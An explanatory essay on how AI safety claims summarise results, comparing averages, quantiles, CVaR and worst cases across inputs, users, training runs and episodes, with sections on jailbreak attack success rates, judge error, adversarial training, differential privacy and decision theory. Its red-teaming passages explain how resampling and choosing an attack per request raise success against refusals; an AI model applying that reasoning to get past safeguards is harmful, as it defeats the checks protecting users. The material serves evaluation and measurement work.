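# Averages and worst cases in AI safety claims: which to use for inputs, users, environments, training runs and episodes

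## What a safety claim ranges over and how results are summarised

Developers and outside testers measure an AI model's safety by sending it requests and counting the harmful outputs. They often publish the result as a single figure, such as "the model fails on 1% of harmful requests". A reader cannot tell from this figure which requests the testers used, how many times they tried each one, what sort of user they had in mind, or which tools and instructions the model had. The reader also cannot tell whether a second model from the same training procedure would do as well, or what would happen over a thousand tasks instead of one.

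Developers rely on these figures to decide whether to deploy a model and which safeguards to ship with it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of this kind.

Two models that behave very differently can have the same average rate of harmful answers. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to one request in a hundred and never to the others, while model B gives a harmful answer to any request 1% of the time. A test that sends each request once will find a rate of about 1% for both. But someone who keeps resending a request to model B will eventually get a harmful answer, whatever the request is, while resending a request to model A doesn't change whether the answer is harmful.

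### The seven axes

An axis is one of the things a safety claim ranges over. Seven axes matter for language models and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions.

| Axis | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The requests the model receives | A request for a phishing email; a question about a drug dose |
| Sampled outputs | One model's answers to the same input | Nine refusals, then a harmful answer |
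| Attacks | Deliberate attempts to get past the model's refusals | The same harmful request, plain and as an attacker has altered it |
| Users | The people who use the model | A teenager in crisis; a software tester |
| Environments | The instructions, tools and data around the model | A plain chat window; access to a company's email |
| Training runs | Executions of one training procedure | Two models from the same code and data but different random seeds |
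| Episodes | Complete runs of a task by an agent | One travel booking, from first search to payment |

For inputs, testers have to decide whether their claim covers a fixed list or the wider population that the list represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, its "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and its "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Estimating the second from the first requires an assumption about how the set was compiled. Most safety testing faces this problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 89% use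 fixed, predefined data.

The word "harmful" in "harmful requests" needs checking too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be fine in two. A model that helpfully answers the last two is wrongly counted as failing twice. A list of harmful requests can also be too narrow. Anthropic treats a user who asks about a drug dose with no bad intent, but at a high risk of harm, as a matter for safety evaluation.

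A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so its outputs for the same prompt can differ. This sampling randomness is new for every output, and a setting called temperature controls its amount. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. A judge model then labelled every output as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. This range overstates how often a refusal turns into real help, because the judge was sometimes inconsistent and a shift from refusal to partial answer counts as much as a shift to full compliance. The variation is still a problem for tests that try each request once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single output agreed with the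 verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time.

Larsen's seeds are sampling seeds. A training run also has a random seed, and two runs of one procedure can produce models with different failure rates. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have reliability measures for this spread. Once the developer picks a model and ships it, however, every user gets that same model. Suppose nine runs in ten produce a model that fails on 0.1% of requests and the tenth produces one that fails on 9.1%. The average over runs is 1%, but no user gets a model with a 1% failure rate. The average describes the training procedure, so it is useful to a developer who plans to run it again, but a customer needs the failure rate of the model on sale.

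Testers often settle the last few axes without mentioning them. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks consist of isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Results from such a benchmark hold for one environment and very short episodes, so they provide little support for a claim about an agent that works for hours with access to files. Testers also tend to overlook the user axis when they count results. If they weight every request equally, a person who sends 500 requests has 500 times the influence of a person who sends one.

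### Four ways to summarise a list of results

A quantifier is the part of a claim that fixes how to treat an axis: "on average over", "for every", "for at least one", "for 99% of". Behind each quantifier is some way of reducing many results to one number. Take ten outputs that a panel has scored for harm from 0 to 100:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 14, 80

The last column of the table shows what happens if the most harmful output scores 40 instead of 80.

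| Summary | Definition | Result | With 40 in place of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The sum of the scores divided by ten | 10 | 6 |
| Worst case | The highest score in the stated set | 80 | 40 |
| 90% quantile | The lowest score that at least 90% of the scores do not exceed | 14 | 14 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | The average of the two highest scores | 47 | 27 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst X% of outcomes, for a stated X. Lowering X moves it from the ordinary average, at 100%, toward the worst case. In this list it reaches the worst case at 10%, which covers a single score.

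The quantile stays at 14 in both columns because it depends only on where the 90% line falls, not on how bad the outputs beyond it are. This makes it a poor summary when the worry is a rare disaster. The worst case holds only over a stated set, here ten outputs, and an eleventh could score 95. Testers who report "the worst case we found" have measured a lower bound on the worst case over all possible inputs.

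The average in the table ranges over degrees of harm, but most published figures average pass/fail results, which are cruder. If the panel had called every score of 10 or more a failure, two of the ten outputs would have failed. The failure rate would be 20%, the average of eight zeros and two ones. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks use such proportions as their main or only measure, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. With pass/fail data, the worst case is hardly informative because it is 1 whenever any output fails. For a failure rate p and a worst fraction a, CVaR is p/a, up to a maximum of 1. At a 1% failure rate, the worst 5% of outputs contain all the failures, so a fifth of that group is harmful.

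### Many tries, and tests without a failure

Let p be the chance that one try ends in failure. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tries all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So

chance of at least one failure in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred. When n times p is small, this chance is close to n times p. The formula holds only when the tries are independent and p is the same each time. It fits repeated requests to model B above, but it greatly overestimates the risk for model A if p is the 1% average. A hundred tries at one randomly chosen request to model A bring a harmful answer 1% of the time, because the tries at any one request either all give a harmful answer or all give a safe one.

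The same expression shows how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose testers run n independent tests and see no failure. The true p could still be above zero, so they look for the largest p that is reasonably compatible with what they saw. The usual convention is to stop at the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

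p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero failures in n independent tests gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million would take about three million.

The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. If a model passed all 876 of Larsen's prompts, the rule would give a limit of about 0.34%. That figure would not carry over to a product, because the prompts come from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and are not a random sample of what real users type. For this reason, Yu and colleagues advise benchmark authors to write "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of "probability". The rule also doesn't limit the worst case over inputs, because a model could pass 300 tests on 300 different requests and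 still fail every time on some other request.

### Attack success rate, threat model and judge

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make a model misbehave on purpose. Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeded under some rule for counting success. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate counts the attacker's goals rather than the attacks. Under one-shot ASR, each goal gets a single attempt. Under best-of-k ASR, a goal counts as achieved if any of k attempts works. Switching from one-shot to best-of-k can raise the ASR of the same model but cannot lower it.

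An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they want, and what knowledge and resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic version with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. These parts and the counting rule define a probability, which the measured ASR estimates. Two ASRs with different counting rules estimate different probabilities, and a larger sample does not make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adopts their distinction, treating choices about attempts and aggregation separately from the accuracy of whoever scores the outputs.

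The scorer is the judge: the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Judges make mistakes in both directions. If a judge catches a share TPR (true positive rate) of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR (false positive rate) of the harmless ones, then for a true success probability α the expected one-shot result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

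In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5 for both), and a judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one gets an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 0.46 and the other 0.60.

Judge errors distort the measured failure rate even more when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and roughly two thirds of the flagged outputs will be false alarms. Missed harm has the opposite effect and makes a clean record look safer than it is. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, n tests without a flagged output give an upper limit of 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n, rather than 3/n. Real judges disagree enough for this to matter. For Llama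 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 32% of prompts changed label under one judge model and 27.3% under another.

### A template for a complete claim

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out, because the definition limits what they can later claim. The guide mainly covers capability tests, but the same advice suits safety claims. Yet only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review state which risks they do not cover.

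A complete claim can take this form:

> For [model], under [threat model], with [judge] applying [criterion for harm], the result is [value and uncertainty], where each axis has [a set or distribution] and [a summary].

Here is one way to fill in the axes for the sentence about 1% of harmful requests, with invented details.

| Axis | Set or distribution | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 requests, drawn at random from all those a filter flagged last month | Average |
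| Sampled outputs | One output per request, at the product's normal temperature | Average |
| Attacks | Only what users had already typed | Average, as part of the inputs |
| Users | Everyone who sent a flagged request, weighted by number of requests | Average |
| Environments | The public chat product, without tools | One fixed case |
| Training runs | The released model | One fixed case |
| Episodes | One message and one reply | One fixed case |

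The threat model is an ordinary user with no special skill who asks once. A trained reviewer judges the thousand outputs against a written policy and finds ten harmful. The harmful rate is therefore 1.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% that accounts for sampling error but not for the reviewer's mistakes.

Changing a single entry can require a different experiment. To replace "average" with "worst case" in the first row, the testers would have to find the request with the highest chance of a harmful output. One output per request is not enough to estimate that chance, so they would need many outputs for each request. They would also have to state whether they averaged over the outputs before or after looking for the worst request.

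## How the order of averaging and taking the worst case changes the number

When testers average over one axis and take the worst case over another, the order of the two steps can change the result. Suppose they test three systems, called Even, Matched and Master-key, by trying three attacks on each of three harmful requests. Each entry under a request is the chance that one attempt produces a harmful output.

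| System | Attack | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Matched | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Matched | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Matched | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Master-key | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Master-key | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
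| Master-key | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average over all nine pairs is 0.3 for every system, so it doesn't distinguish them. Taking the worst case over attacks does, and a tester can do this in two ways. One is to average each attack's success rate over the requests and report the highest of the three averages. The other is to take the highest success rate for each request and average those three rates.

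| System | Average over everything | Best single attack, averaged over requests | Best attack for each request, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Matched | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Master-key | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Against the Matched system, an attacker who has to use the same attack for every request succeeds 30% of the time, while one who can choose a different attack for each request succeeds 90% of the time. Against the Master-key system, the two attackers succeed equally often, because the same attack is best for every request.

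The gap can be much larger with more attacks. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a test of an image classifier with n images and n attacks, where each attack fools the model on a different single image. Each attack alone produces an error rate of 1/n, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image always succeeds. With a hundred images and a hundred attacks, the error rate is 1% for any single attack and 100% for the attacker who chooses per image. Goodfellow recommends combining all the attacks into one that uses the best of them on each image, and judging the defence only by the resulting error rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice, but notes that in practice the error rate from the most effective single attack is often very close to the per-image figure.

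### The inequality and its proof

Write s(a, r) for the success rate of attack a on request r, and M(r) for the highest rate that any attack reaches on request r. Then s(a, r) ≤ M(r) for every attack and every request. Averaging both sides over the requests preserves the inequality, so the average for attack a is at most the average of M(r). The average of M(r) does not depend on a, so this bound also holds for the attack with the highest average:

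max over a of [average over r of s(a, r)] ≤ average over r of [max over a of s(a, r)]

The two sides are equal exactly when one attack reaches M(r) on every request. If no attack does, even the attack with the highest average falls below M(r) on some request and never exceeds it, so its average is lower than the average of M(r). The same is true of a weighted average, as long as every request has positive weight.

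The average of the maxima also cannot exceed the sum of the attacks' averages, because M(r) cannot exceed the sum of all the attacks' rates on request r. With both limits, a reader can work out a range for the average of the maxima from a published table that lists only one average per attack. If three attacks have average success rates of 3%, 5% and 11%, an attacker who chooses the best one for each request succeeds between 11% and 19% of the time. The Matched system reaches its upper limit, since 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9.

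When an attack either always works or never works on a given request, the inequality reduces to a logical implication. If one attack works for all requests, then each request has some attack that works. The reverse does not follow, just as a building in which every door has a key need not have a master key. Measurements of universal jailbreaks concern single attacks that work for all requests, or at least most of them.

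### Who chooses last

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits to an attack before the request arrives, while on the right side the attacker sees the request first. Formulas of this kind list moves in order from left to right, and whoever moves later knows what happened before.

Which order fits depends on the attacker's circumstances. Goodfellow's combined attack assumes that attackers can try many attacks on an image before choosing one. He points out that an attacker who doesn't know the image ahead of time may not have time for this, and that a service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting. Attackers who have their own copy of the model can experiment on it without risking a ban. The same issue arises with databases, where Bun, Steinke and Ullman, in *Make Up Your Mind*, study how much changes when an analyst picks questions one at a time instead of all in advance.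 It also arises in robust Markov decision processes, a reinforcement-learning method that treats the environment as the opponent.

Randomness in sampling outputs also affects the number. Against the Even system, an attacker who picks one attack per request succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who tries all three and keeps any harmful output succeeds 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, if the outputs are independent. Testers can switch between these figures without noticing. If they draw one output for each pair of request and attack, and count a request as broken when any of the three attacks worked, they are measuring the 66% figure.

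To measure the 30%, they have to average each attack's results over repeated outputs before choosing the attack, as Goodfellow suggests for models with random outputs. Measuring the chosen attack again on fresh outputs is safer still, because an attack can have the highest average partly by luck.

### Four definitions with a fixed order

Researchers in several fields have settled on definitions that mix averages and worst cases in a particular order.

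| Definition | Quantifiers, in order |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | On average over inputs, for the worst small change to each input |
| PAC learning | With one learning rule and one sample size, for every data distribution, with high probability over the training examples, on average over new examples |
| Differential privacy | For every dataset, every person and every set of outputs, with probabilities over the algorithm's own noise |
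| Smoothed analysis | For the worst input, on average over small random changes to it |

**Adversarial training** prepares a model for small deliberate changes to its inputs, such as changes to an image that a person would not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the model's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

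average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change from a set S of permitted changes, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The attacker sees the image before choosing the change. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to pick one change and apply it to every image. A model could then score well even though every image had its own small change that fooled the model, just as the Matched system scores 0.3.

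For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers search for it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For any one image, the searches reached similar losses, although they acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes could still exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and the true worst-case accuracies cannot be higher than these measured ones.

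The figures also depend on S, which test designs treat differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises the field for using incompatible success criteria. Some testers fix the size of the change and report how many images the attack succeeds on, while others report the median size of change that an attack needs.

**PAC learning**, short for "probably approximately correct", is the classic theory of how many examples a learner needs. A set of classifiers is PAC learnable if, for any margin ε and any risk δ, one learning rule and one number of examples m work for every data distribution. For each distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, the rule must return a classifier whose average error on new examples is within ε of the best in the set. The rule of three has a similar order: its limit holds for every distribution of requests, and the 95% is a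 probability over the random sample of requests.

If the learning rule could depend on the distribution, every problem would count as PAC learnable, because a rule made for one distribution could return the best classifier without looking at any data. Universal learning makes a milder change. It keeps a single learning rule but lets the speed of learning depend on the distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) shows that some problems can be learned exponentially fast in this sense even though they are not PAC learnable.

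*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) explains that a worst case over all distributions can hide much faster learning on the distribution at hand. Considering a separate learning curve for each distribution avoids this, but a developer who doesn't know the distribution then can't work out in advance the number of examples, m, that will be enough.

**Differential privacy** limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. In the form that Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Differential Privacy*, give in their lecture slides, a randomised algorithm Q has this property if, for all databases b1 and b2 that differ in one person's data and for every set O of outputs,

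Pr[Q(b1) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Q(b2) in O] + δ

The symbols ε and δ now stand for the privacy limits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's noise, and the limit holds in the worst case over everything else.

Averaging over people would make an algorithm look private even if it protected everyone except one person. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) construct a "defence" that reveals only whether one particular record was in the training data. If an attack guesses whether each record in a dataset was in the training data, its rate of correct identifications can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most one divided by the number of records, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 records. Adding records lowers this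 limit and makes the defence look better, but the exposed person still has no privacy.

Aerni and colleagues then retested five real defences and found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had. They both used stronger attacks and looked at the most exposed records, so the order of averaging and taking the worst case does not account for the whole difference.

Averaging over datasets causes a subtler problem because it assumes something about what the attacker knows. In *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, Steinke and Ullman (2020) imagine a database that holds d random features and one secret label for each of n people, all coded as +1 or −1. An analyst asks for a weighted sum of the correlations between the features and the label. If the analyst picks weights of +1 or −1 without knowing the data, one person typically moves the answer by about √d, so noise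 of that size seems enough to hide that contribution. But an attacker who knows one person's features can use them as the weights. That person then contributes d times the secret label, and everyone else together adds random variation of about √(nd).

With 100 people and 10,000 features, the label moves the answer up or down by 10,000. The other people's data vary it by about 1,000 and the noise by about 100, so the attacker can infer the label. Noise scaled to the worst case, about 10,000, would prevent this. The attack works even though the data fit the assumed distribution perfectly, because the attacker chose the question after seeing part of the data. Steinke and Ullman recommend "worst-case privacy, average-case utility", meaning that the privacy guarantee should hold for every dataset, and assumptions about typical data should be used only to claim that the answers are accurate.

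**Smoothed analysis** measures an algorithm's running time by averaging over small random changes to each input, then taking the worst of those averages. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, use it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimisation problems, is usually fast even though specially constructed problems can make it extremely slow. They prove that its smoothed running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In a follow-up with the same title, they describe the method as blurring the plot of running time against input and then finding the highest peak. Blurring almost removes a narrow spike but leaves a broad plateau of slow inputs.

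If the order were reversed, the opponent would see the random change before choosing an input, and could choose one that the change turns into the slowest input. The average would then equal the ordinary worst case, and the explanation would no longer hold. In adversarial training the roles are swapped, so the image is random and the opponent chooses the small change.

### Between the average and the worst case

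A definition can also stop short of "every". Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace "for every small change" with "for most small changes". They choose a distribution over small changes and a tolerance ρ (rho), and count an image as a failure if

Pr over δ [the model misclassifies x + δ] > ρ

With ρ = 1%, an image passes if the model gets it right under at least 99% of random changes. The overall score is the share of images that pass, so it applies a quantile-style criterion to the changes for each image and then averages over images. For losses that are not pass/fail, the definition uses the quantile itself. The quantile is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, which is never smaller than the quantile. Two earlier proposals also have a parameter that moves between the average and the worst case, but Robey and colleagues object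 that its values have no clear meaning, whereas ρ is the share of changes that a developer agrees to ignore.

They argue that some changes can be ignored because a few rare ones cause most of the accuracy lost in worst-case training. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes of data, they prove that this loss shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

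The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The fourth column is the third divided by the second, which assumes that nearly all the images that pass were classified correctly before any change.

| Training | Correct, no changes | Pass at ρ = 1%, of all images | Pass at ρ = 1%, of correctly classified images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 79.17 | 84 | 1.25 |
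| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 98 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 94 | 0.71 |

The probabilistic model passes on 89% of images when the changes are random, but gets fewer than 1% right when an attacker chooses them. The definition allows up to 1% of the possible changes to an image to cause errors, and an attacker needs to find only one of these. A high score is therefore good evidence about how the model handles random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but almost no evidence about how it handles attacks. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, contrast an adversary who searches for the worst change with a "lazy" one who draws a change at random.

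Probabilistic training may not be the better way to make models withstand random changes. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training protected better against random changes than probabilistic training did, and it also protected against attacks. On CIFAR-10 with one type of network, 98.0% of images passed at ρ = 1% after adversarial training, compared with 92.6% after CVaR training. The researchers cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate probabilistic methods.

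Much of the disagreement comes from which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, and they consider it an inconsistency that the code from Robey and colleagues counts all images. In the table above, probabilistic training does better when all images are counted, but adversarial training does better when only correctly classified ones are. Counting all images in the PRBench comparison would put adversarial and CVaR training almost level, at about 82% and 83%. Someone who needs correct answers in noisy conditions should count all images, since a wrong answer is no use whatever caused it. Counting only correctly classified images isolates the damage that the noise does.

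*It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in the definition. A model can misclassify an image and still incur no loss if it gets nearly all the slightly changed versions right. The corrected definition counts a failure if the model misclassifies the original image or more than a share ρ of the changed versions.

Robey and colleagues showed that for some problems probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Raman and colleagues later proved that for every ρ below 1 there are also very simple sets of classifiers for which no learning rule that picks from the set can succeed in the PAC sense. Requiring robustness to most changes instead of all of them therefore does not always make learning easier. The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold at ρ. If the loss instead rises gradually with the share of bad changes,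 the standard approach of minimising the average loss on the training examples works for every set of classifiers that is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense.

The most recent method combines the two kinds of training. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on deliberately harmful changes but give the most extreme ones less weight. They derive the weights from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness in their experiments.

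A similar shift from "always" to "with high probability" has occurred in work on language models. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in a prompt and aggregates the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that success rates fall exponentially as more characters change, rather than dropping to zero, and substitutes the weaker assumption that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The attacker writes the prompt before it is randomly altered, the same order as in smoothed analysis. However, the value of ε comes from experiments with two known kinds of attack, and it would have to be larger for a new attack that tolerates altered characters better.

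## When an average is the right summary and when the worst case is

Anyone who writes a safety claim has to choose a summary for each axis separately. Five questions help with the choice.

| Question about the axis | An average fits if | A worst case or a tail measure fits if |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the value? | Chance or ordinary users do | An adversary who can study the system does |
| Do harms add up? | Each failure costs little | One failure can be ruinous |
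| Can one person's gain offset another's loss? | Yes, for example through a refund | No |
| Is the distribution known and stable? | Yes | No |
| Do failures occur independently? | Yes | No, many can occur at once |

Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets a harmful answer out of a model. If all phrasings are equally common, ordinary users come across it about once in 100,000 requests, and the average describes their risk well. An attacker who finds the phrasing gets a harmful answer every time and can share the phrasing with others, so its rarity affects only how long the search takes.

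Many harms add up. If a shop's assistant wrongly refunds $20 in 1% of 50,000 conversations, the shop loses $10,000, no matter which conversations went wrong. But if an agent deletes the only copy of the shop's records, no number of correct refunds makes up for it. The shop then needs to know the chance of this happening at least once during the whole deployment, rather than the chance per conversation. That is still a probability, so a ruinous failure does not by itself make the worst case the right summary.

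Gains and losses are harder to add up when they fall on different people. Suppose an update to a health chatbot saves 999 users ten minutes each and gives one user advice that puts them in hospital. That user gets nothing from the time the others saved. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about a similar problem, which was what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Harsanyi assumed that each person had an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose the principles with the highest average welfare. Rawls ruled out the use of probabilities and argued for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they differed over moral ideals and that neither had made a technical mistake. If so, a developer cannot use test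 data to decide whether to average over users.

A company that replaces one support chatbot with another can draw test requests from last month's conversations. The developer of a model that anyone can build products on has no such record, so an average over its test set partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the tests. A worst-case guarantee would avoid this problem. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that with such a guarantee, users don't need to know which inputs matter for their application, which suits general-purpose software such as a programming language's default sorting routine. However, language models lack the good worst-case guarantees that sorting routines have.

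Dependence between failures can matter a great deal even when it leaves the average unchanged. If a million users each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the average is 1,000 failures a year. When the failures are independent, there will be close to 1,000 every year, which a support team can prepare for. When they all have the same cause and happen together, there will be none in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million in the remaining year.

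The same thing can happen to one person who deals with several organisations. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, one good applicant in a thousand gets no offer when the employers' mistakes are independent, but the figure can be one in ten when they share a model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) measures the chance that all the models fail the same person, as well as each model's error rate. Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models were more correlated with one another than with the correct answers, especially if they came from the same company or were large. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

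### The case for always averaging

A defender of averages can reply that they mislead only when testers average the wrong thing. In expected utility theory, a decision-maker gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results, so the average already takes rare disasters into account. Suppose model C causes a minor harm of 1 unit in 1% of requests, while model D causes a disaster of 10 million units in one request in a million. Model D fails 10,000 times less often, but its expected harm is 10 units per request, compared with 0.01 for model C.

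Expected utility can also handle several of the other problems. The loss from a ruinous failure can include everything that would have followed if the failure hadn't happened. Harm to someone who is already badly off can count for more. If utilities are assigned to a year's total failures instead of to each failure, a year with a million failures can count as more than a thousand times as bad as a year with a thousand.

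A mathematical argument also concludes that rational people must choose this way. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, derives expected utility from the basic rules of probability and two further principles. The first is that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, whatever process produces them. The second is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Harsanyi considered both "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions".

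In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, leads to absurd decisions because it ignores how unlikely that worst case is. Cass Sunstein illustrates this objection in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin selects option B. If applied only to harmful outputs, it would also favour a model that refuses every request.

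### When the probabilities are unknown

To calculate an expected utility, a decision-maker needs probabilities, and sometimes there is no good basis for any. Daniel Ellsberg described a simple case in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A for either colour. No single set of probabilities fits these preferences. Preferring urn A for black implies that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, and the same goes for red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

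Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) propose an explanation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. A person who knows too little to settle on one distribution considers a set of them, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest. This rule averages within each distribution and takes the worst case across them. If the person thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, and values each dollar equally, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $30 and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

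Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's example, a person could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B. This wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, while a bet on a fixed colour is worth $30. Under ordinary expected utility, someone who is indifferent between the two colours gains nothing by mixing the bets.

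The rule becomes more cautious as the set of distributions grows. It is ordinary expected utility when the set contains one distribution and maximin when it contains every possible distribution, and a developer can choose a set in between. Suppose a chatbot had harm rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.1% in three countries, and the developer doesn't know which of them a fourth country will resemble. Under the rule, the developer would plan for 1.1%, which is cautious but far less pessimistic than judging the launch by its worst possible conversation.

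Economists still disagree about whether this is rational or merely common. Klaus Nehring, an economist at the University of California, Davis, agrees with critics who say that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He argues that people should aim for choices that are robust to what they don't know, instead of simply avoiding options with unknown odds.

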